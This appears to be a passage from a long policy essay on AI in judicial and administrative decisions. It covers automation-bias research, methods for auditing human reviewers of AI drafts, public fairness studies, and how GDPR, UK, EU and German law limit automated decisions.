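The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the suit, *Phillips v. Parlade*, in August 2026. The legal test depends on the type of act, and issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal function of a judge, so how the state judge reached the ruling made no difference. Navarro did not decide whether the allegation was true.

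Eugene Volokh, whose theory of slippery slopes the first section described, pointed out in Reason that litigants can still raise such a complaint on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. The ruling therefore does not permit judges to let AI decide cases. But it does prevent litigants from winning damages from a judge in a federal lawsuit, and the remaining remedies work only if litigants find out that the judge used AI.

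### How chatbots bypass the small cases

Disputes about care-home payments can involve considerable sums, and nothing about a chatbot would have prevented Jeanniot from using it in a larger case. A judge could also use one in a custody dispute or when setting a prison sentence, without a court first automating parking appeals or a legislature approving wider automation.

Automating small cases can't be a necessary step towards machine influence over serious decisions if judges can already use chatbots in serious cases, which weakens one part of the critics' causal claim. Banning every court from automating small claims would not have prevented the award in Quebec. Automation may still make machine influence over serious decisions more likely or give it official approval, as Estonia's plans for consumer loans suggest.

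The habit that critics worry about could also form outside the courtroom. A judge who has used a chatbot for two years to draft emails and summarise articles, mostly without trouble, may start to trust it with a case file. Court records would not show the small decisions that built this trust.

Judges' use of chatbots also can't be checked the way official systems can. Virginia could pilot its risk scores because it knew which courts were using them, and Estonia can count its payment orders, but nobody can easily count the judges who paste documents into a chatbot. Viljar Peep, who manages judicial reform at Estonia's justice ministry, said in July 2025 that "nobody really knows" how legal professionals are using freely available AI tools.

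The known cases are a poor guide to how common judges' use of AI is. They come from judges who disclosed their use, decision-makers whose errors revealed it, and litigants who alleged it. They leave out judges who said nothing and, through care or luck, made no errors that revealed their use.

A chatbot that one judge chooses to use still has less authority than an official system, because other judges might not use it and no rule makes its answer the default. An error in Robodebt's averaging rule affected hundreds of thousands of people, while Jeanniot's award affected the parties to one dispute. That difference would shrink if many judges relied on the same few models, because a mistake those models share could recur in many courtrooms even if no court had officially adopted the models.

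## Studies of people who check machine decisions and people who receive them

Several safeguards in these histories depend on a person who checks the machine's work, such as the clinician who reviews a WISeR refusal or the arbitrator who signs an AI draft. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this checking. More recently, researchers have also studied how people feel when a machine decides a case. If the public doesn't mind much, an institution that extends automation can expect fewer objections.

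### Cockpit experiments of the 1990s

The early experiments used simulated cockpits, because aircraft were heavily automated long before courts were. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 volunteers steer and manage the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and fixed faults. They were also supposed to notice when the system missed a fault and step in.

Volunteers whose system switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught 82% of the faults it missed. Those whose system stayed equally reliable throughout caught only 33%, an example of automation complacency.

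In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they detected faults very efficiently however reliable the system was. So people can check a machine well if checking is their whole job, but few appeals offices work that way. A clerk who reviews drafts between phone calls is closer to the volunteers in the first experiment.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) examined how people respond when a machine's advice conflicts with other evidence. Half of the 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator with a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions, and the other half used the gauges alone. The researchers told everyone with the computer that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

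When the computer failed to report a problem, students using it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded 97% of the time. When it gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

Researchers call the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. Both could easily happen in an appeals office. The software's summary might leave out a payslip, and a clerk who never opens the file would not notice. Or the draft might say an appeal arrived too late, and the clerk might sign it even though the postmark shows otherwise.

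In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the automation had not flagged, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unflagged problems. This may be because a warning can lead people to question what is on the screen but doesn't help them notice what is missing.

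*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of this research, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. It also reported that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate their complacency.

### Officials who don't simply defer

An engine gauge has a correct reading, and a volunteer has no reason to want it to be high or low. Officials often have opinions about the people whose cases they decide, which can make them either more or less willing to accept a machine's advice.

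Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, scholars of public administration, published three Dutch experiments in 2023. They showed people a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

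The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. Participants were also more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from a human.

The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. They did not generally defer to the algorithm either, and they did not show the ethnic pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc thought this might be due to a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results when pursuing parents over childcare benefits. If so, a public failure in one part of government made officials elsewhere more careful.

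In another Dutch experiment, police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system for predicting crime. According to *'Just like I thought'*, the officers followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition and did not trust the system blindly. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

The Dutch experiments tested whether people defer to an unfamiliar system because it is a machine. Mostly they didn't, which fits with the American judges who went back to overriding risk scores. These findings are compatible with the cockpit experiments because complacency comes from experience of a machine that keeps being right, and a short experiment with an unfamiliar system doesn't give people that experience.

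The police experiment also suggests that human checkers will miss errors that fit what they already believe. A clerk who thinks most parking appeals are just excuses will probably check a draft decision carefully if it accepts a weak excuse, but sign one that rejects a true story. Review by this clerk would catch errors in drivers' favour but miss many that leave drivers paying charges they don't owe.

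### Law students checking debt cases

Language models now draft reasons and cite evidence, unlike the cockpit computers of the 1990s. One of the best recent experiments on checking their work comes from Los Angeles, where debt collectors ask the county's Superior Court for as many as 30,000 default judgments a year. A default judgment lets the creditor win because the defendant hasn't responded, and only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and are supposed to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in that time.

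Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026) worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant for this job. It reads the creditor's filings, which average about 55 pages, and recommends whether to find each requirement satisfied. For example, it might report that the creditor sued within the four-year limit and quote the line that gives the date of the last payment. The reviewer can open the original page to check the quotation.

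The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster.

The gains depended on the type of defect.

| Defect | Times it occurred | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw that should defeat the claim | 11 | 8 | 9 |
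| Request for more than the original claim | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Problem with the debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |

Most of these differences amount to a single case, so they prove little on their own. The exception is requests for too much money, where the assistant seems to have helped a lot. It also prevented some wrongful rejections of creditors' valid claims.

Students accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Students with the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements.

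This is much more encouraging than the cockpit experiments. But the students had one task, and the assistant was wrong in 2% to 13% of cases, depending on the requirement. Both conditions help keep people alert. The assistant also ran on an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, GPT-5 made no errors on a legal test that researchers had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A tidy test is easier than a real case file with missing pages, and the judges may have had reasons for departing from the strict legal answer, but newer models are clearly making fewer mistakes.

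Better drafts are good for the people whose cases they concern, but they make the checker's job harder. A clerk who reviews 20 drafts a day would see a wrong one every two or three days if 2% were wrong, but only about every ten weeks if 0.1% were. Consistently reliable automation like this made Parasuraman's volunteers stop looking for errors.

There don't yet seem to be published experiments that follow judges or officials through months of reviewing such drafts.

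### How worse checking can look like better software

Suppose an agency's software drafts 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong, and the person checking them never overrides a correct draft. At first she is careful and catches 70% of the errors, so she overrides 14 drafts and lets six wrong decisions through. A year later, after thousands of good drafts, she catches only 30% of the errors in a similar batch, so she overrides six drafts and lets 14 wrong decisions through.

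Her manager doesn't know which drafts are wrong and sees only how often she agrees with the software. That rate has risen from 98.6% to 99.4%, while the number of wrong decisions has more than doubled.

An improvement in the software could have produced the same figure.

| | Wrong drafts | Overridden | Wrong decisions issued | Agreement with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful checker | 20 | 14 | 6 | 98.6% |
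| Less careful checker | 20 | 6 | 14 | 99.4% |
| Better software, careful checker | 9 | 6 | 3 | 99.4% |

The last two rows look identical to the manager, although one has nearly five times as many wrong decisions as the other. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of drafts and the checker catches a share *c* of those errors, the override rate is *e* × *c*. A low override rate could mean that *e* is low, *c* is low, or both.

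This is dangerous because the manager probably decides what happens next. At 99.4% agreement, he might reasonably ask why he is paying someone to approve almost everything, and let the software issue decisions alone. He might also recommend it to the department that handles benefit fraud. He would be citing real figures from a working system, and reviewers would have trouble finding the flaw.

A court in Los Angeles shows how a reviewer's agreement can mislead, although it was reviewing debt collectors' requests rather than machine drafts. Worledge and colleagues examined a sample of 92 requests for default judgment. The court had rejected none of them for failing the requirements the researchers studied, but the researchers found that six had flaws that should have prevented a judgment.

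That also makes it unfair to compare AI review with an ideal of careful human justice. The court's staff had only a few minutes for each claim and were approving flawed ones without any AI.

### Planted errors and blind second decisions

The agency could test how careful its checker is by slipping 50 drafts with known errors into her work over several months and intercepting them before they reached anyone. If she caught 35 the first time and only 15 when the test was repeated a year later, her attention would clearly have declined. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

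The agency could also use the share of planted errors the reviewer catches to estimate how many real errors she misses. If she catches 30% of planted errors and overrides six real drafts, about 20 real drafts were probably wrong, and the other 14 became decisions.

Fifty planted errors would be enough to detect a fall in the share caught from 70% to 30%, but the agency would need about 350 in each period to detect a fall from 70% to 60%. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones. A wrong driver's name in a draft is easier to spot than a missing witness, so an agency that planted only easy errors would overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

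Planting many errors would also distort the measurement, since the checker would see more mistakes and probably pay more attention. In the cockpit experiment, people watched an unreliable system more closely, so regularly planting a few errors might usefully keep a checker alert even when nearly all the real drafts are correct.

The other test is to have a second person decide a random sample of cases from the original documents, without seeing the software's draft or the first decision. If the second person sees either one, the two people are in effect working as a crew, and the crews in the simulator did no better than individuals.

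In the Los Angeles researchers' audit, law students reviewed 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, spending an average of 14 minutes on each. The researchers took the majority view of three students on every requirement. They found that 4% of the judgments should never have been granted and that 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

Blind review can reveal types of error that nobody would think to plant, but it needs many cases when errors are rare. In a random sample of 200 decisions, the agency would expect about one wrong decision from the careful checker and three from the less careful one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Distinguishing the two reliably would take roughly 2,400 decisions from each period. A national benefits agency could review that many, but a small parking office could not.

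An agency could combine the two methods, using planted errors to monitor the checkers and occasional blind reviews to find out what kinds of error to plant. Either method would cost far less than Robodebt did. Recording how long people spend on each file is cheaper still, and would have shown that Cigna's doctors were signing refusals in seconds, but people can spend a long time on a file without checking it carefully.

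### How fair people think a machine judge is

Planted errors and blind reviews measure accuracy. People who receive a decision usually can't tell whether it is accurate, so they judge it partly by how the institution reached it.

For *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had 1,710 Americans each read a story about a man named John who loses a case. In one version, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudged lens. In another, a court denies him bail on a drug charge. In the third, he gets the maximum 15-year sentence for manslaughter after he robs a bank and a teller dies of a heart attack during the robbery.

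The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and the researchers described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John had a hearing and whether outsiders could follow the reasoning. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair.

The algorithm scored 0.466 points lower on average. The results by scenario, which can be calculated from the study's regression, are more relevant to whether automation spreads from small cases to serious ones.

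| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap is wider in more serious cases, but the differences between scenarios are not statistically significant. The stakes may still matter, because within the usual margin of error, the gap in sentencing could be anywhere from slightly narrower than in the refund case to 0.65 points wider.

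The stories also differ in more than the stakes. Whether a lens has a smudge is a factual question, while sentencing involves moral judgment. Participants may have sympathised with a customer whose retailer had forced him into arbitration, which might explain why they rated an algorithm that imposes 15 years in prison as fairer than a human who refuses a refund. A cleaner test would keep the dispute the same and change only the sum, for instance from $50 to $50,000.

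The researchers repeated the bail scenario with about 5,000 people, who rated human decisions 0.578 points fairer than algorithmic ones. A hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.287 points and understandable reasoning raised it by 0.295, and neither effect clearly differed between humans and algorithms. Together these gains total 0.582 points, almost the same as the gap. People would therefore probably rate an algorithm that hears the defendant and explains its reasoning about as fair as a human who does neither.

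An exploratory analysis suggested that the gap came mainly from doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness, and less from a feeling that only a human could understand John. If that is right, public resistance to machine judges may weaken as AI gets more accurate.

Giving reasons also helps. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three government decisions, about moving a refugee to another city, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student to a master's programme. Some participants read only the result. Others read that the decision followed the applicable regulations, which explains nothing. The rest saw the general rule, and some of them also saw how it applied to the individual or what would have changed the outcome.

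Individual reasons made decisions seem fairer, especially automated ones, which in some cases then seemed as fair as human decisions. Language models can write such reasons at almost no cost. But persuasive reasons can accompany a wrong decision, as the Quebec arbitrator's award showed, and the people in this experiment could not check whether the reasons were sound.

Henning and Langenbach mention earlier studies in which participants preferred automation to a human, including one on traffic control. This preference may help explain why reformers suggest starting with traffic cases, although people who like speed cameras may not want software to judge a driver's excuse.

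### A brief human review is reassuring

Most institutions that use AI for serious decisions keep a human reviewer, and newer experiments tested what the public thinks of that arrangement. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about arbitration, bail and sentencing decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. Hermstrüwer (2026) explains in a seminar abstract with the same title that the human's review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief.

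Participants again rated the algorithm less fair than the human, but adding a human review, even a brief one, closed the gap. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 264 participants, who rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like those by a human alone.

Human review fully closed the gap among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Hermstrüwer adds that Black participants rated the combined procedure less fair than White participants did. The abstracts don't explain this difference. People who have reason to distrust human officials may be less reassured when one reviews their case.

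The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed automatic process look legitimate. This is worrying in the example of the 1,000 drafts, where the checker who went from catching 14 errors to catching six would still sign each decision. People who accept a brief review as fair would have little reason to notice that it had become briefer.

But these participants were reading about strangers. Someone who has just lost their own benefits might care a great deal whether the reviewer opened the file. *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) brought participants closer to that position by having them play a game in which players can contribute to a common fund, with human or automated punishers. A similar experiment could vary the size of the punishment and how carefully a human reviews it.

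### Why regular users might trust AI more

A survey by the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the legal research company Jus Mundi found higher trust among regular users. Someone who fears that machines will gradually gain authority might see this as early evidence that familiarity increases trust. The AAA has an obvious reason to welcome the same interpretation.

The difference could arise even if nobody's opinion had changed. Suppose 50 of 100 arbitrators already trust AI and 50 are wary of it, and that 40 of the trusting arbitrators and 10 of the wary ones start using AI tools regularly. If nobody changes their mind, a survey a year later would show that 80% of regular users trust AI, compared with 20% of everyone else.

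Users who give up on AI after a bad experience would further widen the gap in trust between regular users and other people. An arbitrator who catches a chatbot inventing a case may stop using it, and a survey would then count her among the people who don't regularly use AI. Her low trust would make it look as though using AI increases trust, even though using it reduced hers.

Surveying the same people before and after they start using AI would show whether any of them changed their minds, but it would not rule out other influences, such as a year of news about better models.

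### Whether habits carry over to serious cases

The critics' prediction holds only if people who have become used to machine decisions on small matters, such as parking appeals, are then more accepting of them, or check them less, on serious ones. No published experiment appears to test this directly.

The existing research comes close to testing whether automating small disputes leads to machine authority over serious ones. The cockpit experiments show that people check a machine less after good experience with it, but the task and the stakes stayed the same. Chen and colleagues compared small and serious cases, but each participant in their first study saw only one, so nobody could develop a habit on small cases before seeing a serious one. The AAA survey asked people with different amounts of experience about AI in general, so it can't show whether experience changed their views or whether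 people who already held those views were more likely to seek out the experience.

The National Center for State Courts (2023), which supports American state courts, suggested that people may be so used to search engines that they will accept the use of AI to gather the initial information in a case. It did not test this idea.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly dividing benefit officials into two groups. For three months, one group would review AI drafts, nearly all of them correct, on requests to repay a small debt in instalments, while the other group handled the same requests without AI. Both groups would then review AI drafts on suspected fraud, some with planted errors. If the first group caught fewer of those errors, reviewing AI drafts in small cases would have made them less careful with serious ones.

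The researchers could test acceptance as well as vigilance by asking both groups at the end whether the agency should let the software decide fraud cases alone. A similar experiment with members of the public could give some people several small machine decisions before they vote on whether a machine should make a larger one.

The effect could be in either direction. People might read every page of a fraud case regardless of their earlier experience, because a mistake could ruin someone. They might also have learned where the software tends to go wrong and catch more errors than the group without experience. A third group, whose small cases contained frequent mistakes, would show whether seeing errors early makes people warier later, as the benefits scandal may have done for the Dutch civil servants.

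## Where judges and lawmakers draw the line

Judges and lawmakers have to set limits without knowing whether habits formed on small cases carry over to serious ones. Two senior British judges have proposed limits based on consent and on what a person could lose. Most existing laws instead base their limits on how much a human is involved or on the type of decision.

### Consent as the limit

Geoffrey Vos, the English judge who cites eBay as a model, set out his limit in a Sydney lecture, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026). He thinks courts should not impose a machine-made decision on anyone who hasn't given free and fully informed consent. His main reason is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal". He believes an AI can probably never be one, though he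 acknowledges some disagree.

This limit does not depend on the size of a case. Vos expects machines to start with calculations, such as damages for medical negligence or the value of shares in a shareholder dispute. Damages for someone disabled by a botched operation can run into millions.

Vos cites eBay to show that people already accept machine decisions. But eBay's users agree to its dispute rules when they open an account, which falls well short of the informed consent he wants in court. Automatic conviction in England would be a harder case. The train passenger agrees to be convicted, but may be giving up the defence for broken ticket machines without having heard of it.

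Pressure can also make consent less free. Vos imagines litigants choosing between a free or cheap answer from a machine within minutes and a wait of months or years for a judge. The government largely controls the length of that wait. If it employed fewer judges, more people would choose the machine, and the increase would look like growing public confidence.

The consent rule also leaves out machine-assisted decisions, and Vos says the problem he finds most difficult is where to draw the line between these and decisions made by a machine. AI can advise a judge much faster than the judge can check the advice. He predicts that a judge given 1,000 decisions will end up approving the machine's recommendations because of "economic and time pressures". The parties in those cases would in effect get a machine decision without having agreed to one. If he is right about the pressures, a consent rule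 won't protect people unless another rule specifies how much work the judge must do.

### A kettle or a home

Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, would draw the line according to what people stand to lose. In *AI and Civil Justice*, a speech he gave in Oxford in May 2026, he guessed that the average taxpayer may be happy for a robot to decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human judge if the case threatened their liberty, home, access to their children or solvency.

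Briggs calls whether robots should replace judges a "democratic question". He thinks judges should not decide it, because the public pays for judges and has to live with the decisions. He also thinks the threshold is hard to define and may well shift.

His guess about taxpayers comes from discussions during a review of the civil courts that he finished in 2016. The fairness experiments support it only weakly, because participants' preference for humans was not clearly stronger in serious cases.

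A threshold that depends on public opinion also depends on what the public is used to. Suppose voters in 2027 accept automated rulings on claims under £500 but reject them for evictions. Ten years later, after millions of uneventful small rulings, they might vote to accept them for evictions too. Critics would be right that the first decision helped lead to the second, but the second would still be a proper democratic decision made after open debate, so they would be wrong to say that nobody had examined it.

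Briggs also asks what happens if judges mostly review an AI agent's work. The agent could plan how to decide a case, reach a result and write the first draft, leaving the judge to approve the plan and read the draft. He doubts that litigants would then get the human judge they expect, and he wonders how well such a job would maintain judges' skills. After ten years of reading drafts, a judge might struggle with the unusual case the software can't handle.

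### A pilot rule that lasted almost ten years

Temporary rules can last for years in the English courts. In 2015 some London courts introduced CE-File, a system for filing documents online, under a hastily drafted pilot rule called Practice Direction 51O. The rule spread with CE-File to other courts, and nobody corrected its drafting errors until the courts retired it in 2025, as Briggs recounts.

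The CE-File pilot shows that people can keep extending a temporary arrangement because it is convenient, though it isn't an example of growing machine authority, since CE-File doesn't decide cases. Pilot rules are useful because courts can change them quickly while the software is still developing, but in this case the courts made no substantive change for almost a decade.

In his 2016 review, Briggs recommended a committee to think through the rules for online courts before the technology arrived. Parliament created the committee in 2022, in the same Act that provided for automatic convictions, and by May 2026 it had still issued no final rules. Meanwhile, officials and judges discussed the aims of the new systems in private working groups, several of which included Briggs. He wants the aims of AI in the courts worked out in public, and before judges depend on it.

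### Refusing machine judges even for simple cases

Raisul Islam Sourav, the legal researcher who objected in Stuff to labelling cases as simple, opposes letting AI decide even the cases given that label. He argues that people have a right to be judged by a human being, who can recognise suffering or remorse, and that sending small cases to machines would create two tiers of justice. He also doubts that automation would bring savings, because the software needs constant auditing and people who distrust its decisions will appeal.

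The objection to two tiers is strong because people with small claims often have little money. However, a lower tier already exists. The Los Angeles court rushes through its default judgments, and many people with a good small claim never bring it at all. A pilot program could test whether a machine would treat them worse, and could also count the appeals. Sourav's argument for a human judge doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes, so making the AI more accurate would not address it.

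Sourav accepts AI for court administration and clerical work, so he also has to defend a line between that work and judging. What a summary of a case file leaves out can decide the case, even though summarising looks like clerical work.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted machine-made decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. An organisation can automate such a decision if a contract makes that necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

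Article 22 can apply however small the sum. It covers a €60 penalty, for example, because the penalty has a legal effect. An online shop's choice of which product to recommend is normally not covered, because it has no significant effect. The article also excludes decisions in which a human takes a real part, and disputes between companies, because the GDPR protects only individuals. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exclusion for human involvement in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

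EU lawmakers may yet move this line. The European Commission has proposed replacing the right with a permission to automate on three legal bases. Eleven business federations supported the change in SPCR's *Joint Business Statement* (2026), arguing that it matches how modern services operate and would keep the right to human intervention. An early draft from the member states dropped the proposal, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, and the federations were still campaigning for it in June. The member states agreed their position on the wider reform on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and will then negotiate with the member states.

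### Britain's looser version

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation can generally let software alone make significant decisions about people. It must tell them about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act is stricter about decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records. These provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive approach.

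The safeguards mostly help people who use them, as the right of appeal did under Robodebt.

The new safeguards don't apply to a decision if there was "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations that define what this means in particular cases. They could declare that reading a summary is enough, so that the safeguards wouldn't cover anyone whose case was handled that way. They could also declare that signing refusals in batches doesn't count. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, as they must when ministers add offences to the automatic conviction scheme.

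Ministers can also declare that a type of decision isn't significant, but only if it has no legal effect. Parking penalties do have legal effect, so they stay covered unless Parliament changes the Act.

The same Act has a much weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services, whose decisions can be among the most serious. It treats their decisions as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision therefore doesn't count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

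### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a court research the facts and the law or apply the law to the facts, along with similar uses in arbitration. This applies equally to a €250 claim for a delayed flight and a murder trial. People must be able to oversee such systems effectively, but as Vos notes, the Act does not ban machines from advising judges.

A system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence the decision, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, prepares material or improves work that a human has already finished. Transcribing a hearing would normally qualify. Frankfurt's Frauke might too, because the judge decides who wins before choosing the text. A tool like Taiwan's, which drafts the verdict first, probably wouldn't. The company supplying the system is the first to assess whether it is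 exempt.

Programs that only follow rules written by people are generally not AI under the Act. For that reason, Robodebt's averaging probably would not have counted as AI, despite the harm it did, and neither would Estonia's payment orders.

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them in a regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new date for courts as 2 December 2027. Courts therefore have another sixteen months to adopt systems and get used to them before the rules apply. The Commission can also amend the list and the exemptions, within limits, unless the Parliament or the member states object.

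### Germany's rule on discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, lets software issue an official decision alone only if a law authorises it and the official has no discretion or margin of assessment. Software could therefore issue a licence that the law guarantees to anyone who meets fixed criteria, but it could not choose which of two deserving youth clubs gets a €500 grant.

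Under this rule, software can't make some very small decisions but can make some very large ones. A separate provision lets German tax offices issue fully automated assessments, however much the taxpayer owes. Social benefits also have their own provision, which doesn't contain the bar on automating discretionary decisions.

The discretion test would not have stopped Robodebt, because dividing a year's income by 26 requires no discretion. Requiring a law to authorise automation would have been a bigger obstacle, since officials would have had to ask parliament for a power their own lawyers doubted they had. Parliament can also make a decision eligible for automation without mentioning computers, by replacing an official's discretion with a fixed rule.

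Suppose an agency wants software alone to refuse a person's request to pay a €60 fee in instalments. The answer varies a lot.

| Law | Could software refuse alone? | Who could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only under an exception, such as a law that authorises it | EU lawmakers, or a national parliament using the exception |
| UK Act | Yes, with the safeguards | Parliament, and ministers in part |
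| AI Act's rules for courts | They would not apply, because the agency isn't a court | EU lawmakers, and the Commission in part |
| German section 35a | No, if the official may weigh the person's circumstances | The German parliament |

### When a small decision isn't small

None of these laws relies mainly on the sum at stake, although that is what people usually mean by "low stakes". A dispute over a small sum can still have serious consequences. In England, someone who loses the dispute over the kettle and doesn't pay within a month will normally have the judgment on a public register for six years, and a landlord or mortgage lender may turn them down because of it. A small dispute can therefore affect someone's home, even though Briggs's threshold puts the two on different sides.

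*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes a related argument about police forces. An officer uses AI to summarise an incident report, which looks like a minor convenience. Later, a supervisor reads only the summary when deciding whether a child needs protection. Nobody has reclassified the summary as high-stakes. The stakes depended on who would use the summary and for what, which the officer could not have known when asking for it.

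They also argue that many small uses add up. If every officer uses AI to draft reports and summarise evidence, the tools can influence what the whole force knows, even though no single use would lead to an audit. Adding another use for a general-purpose model takes only the time needed to write a prompt, and the new use doesn't have to appear in any contract or budget.

Small penalties can add up for one person too. A British driver who collects twelve penalty points within three years normally loses their licence for at least six months. A delivery driver who already has nine could lose their job over one more routine speeding penalty.

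Relins and Birks suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes. This would avoid arguments about the threshold, but it would also give a letter about a lost umbrella the same scrutiny as a decision to arrest someone. Auditors have limited time, so in practice they would still have to rank uses. It would make more sense to ask, before approving a use, who else will read the output and what is the worst decision those readers could make. Relins and Birks also base their account of cumulative influence on reasoning about how police forces work, not on measurements.

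They argue more convincingly that checking an AI analysis properly can mean repeating the work. The AI Arbitrator's human reviewers also face this problem.

### The case for starting small

Many people with small disputes get no decision. Briggs found in 2016 that the main weakness of English civil justice was poor access for small and moderate claims, because lawyers cost too much and people who sue risk having to pay the other side's costs if they lose. A tenant owed £400 by a former landlord may give up. For that tenant, a machine that is right 95% of the time would be a large improvement, even if a careful judge would be right more often.

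Courts are also under growing pressure. Free chatbots now help people write claims that are good enough to file, and Briggs expects a "tsunami" of them. A chatbot can draft a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer to read it. English civil courts once made a surplus of about £100 million a year, but that disappeared in the pandemic, and any new money will probably go to criminal courts first. If courts refuse automation in these conditions, people may keep their right to a human judge but wait years to exercise it.

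Mistakes about money are also easier to put right. If software wrongly decides 1% of 10,000 claims worth £60 each, the total error is £6,000, and the court can refund it with interest. If it wrongly detains 1% of 10,000 people, 100 people lose time that nobody can give back. Software's critics tend to overlook that its mistakes are easier to trace than an official's. When a rule is wrong, an agency can search its records for everyone the rule affected, as the Australian government eventually did after Robodebt. It is much harder to find everyone whom an official treated wrongly because of tiredness.

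Small cases are also the best place to gather evidence, because there are so many of them. If auditors check a random sample of decisions and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below three divided by the sample size. To show that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong, they would therefore need to check about 3,000 decisions and find no errors. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal could check that many within a year by auditing about one appeal in eight, while a court that tries thirty manslaughter cases a year would take a century to accumulate enough cases.

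A ban on official trials would also leave judges' private use of chatbots, which nobody can audit in this way.

All this makes a strong case for trying AI on small disputes, but it doesn't show that good results there justify serious uses. We can learn a fair amount from £60 contract claims about £6,000 claims that involve the same questions, but very little about whether the software can judge which parent a child should live with. Relins and Birks warn that findings about general-purpose AI transfer poorly from one setting to another, so each new type of decision would need its own evidence.

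### What would make a trial a real test

A trial of an automated system can only inform a later decision if it could also have led to the system's removal. For that to be possible, the institution would have to accept several conditions before the trial started.

The scope should specify the type of case, the largest sum, what the human reviewer must do and which AI model is in use. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, the earlier results come from a system that is no longer in use. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a way for American agencies to handle such changes. Each AI system would have a public-law file documenting its purpose, versions, evaluation and monitoring. An update would need a new official process if it effectively changed the rule the system applies. Courts would give more weight to an agency's decisions if the agency had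 audited its AI properly.

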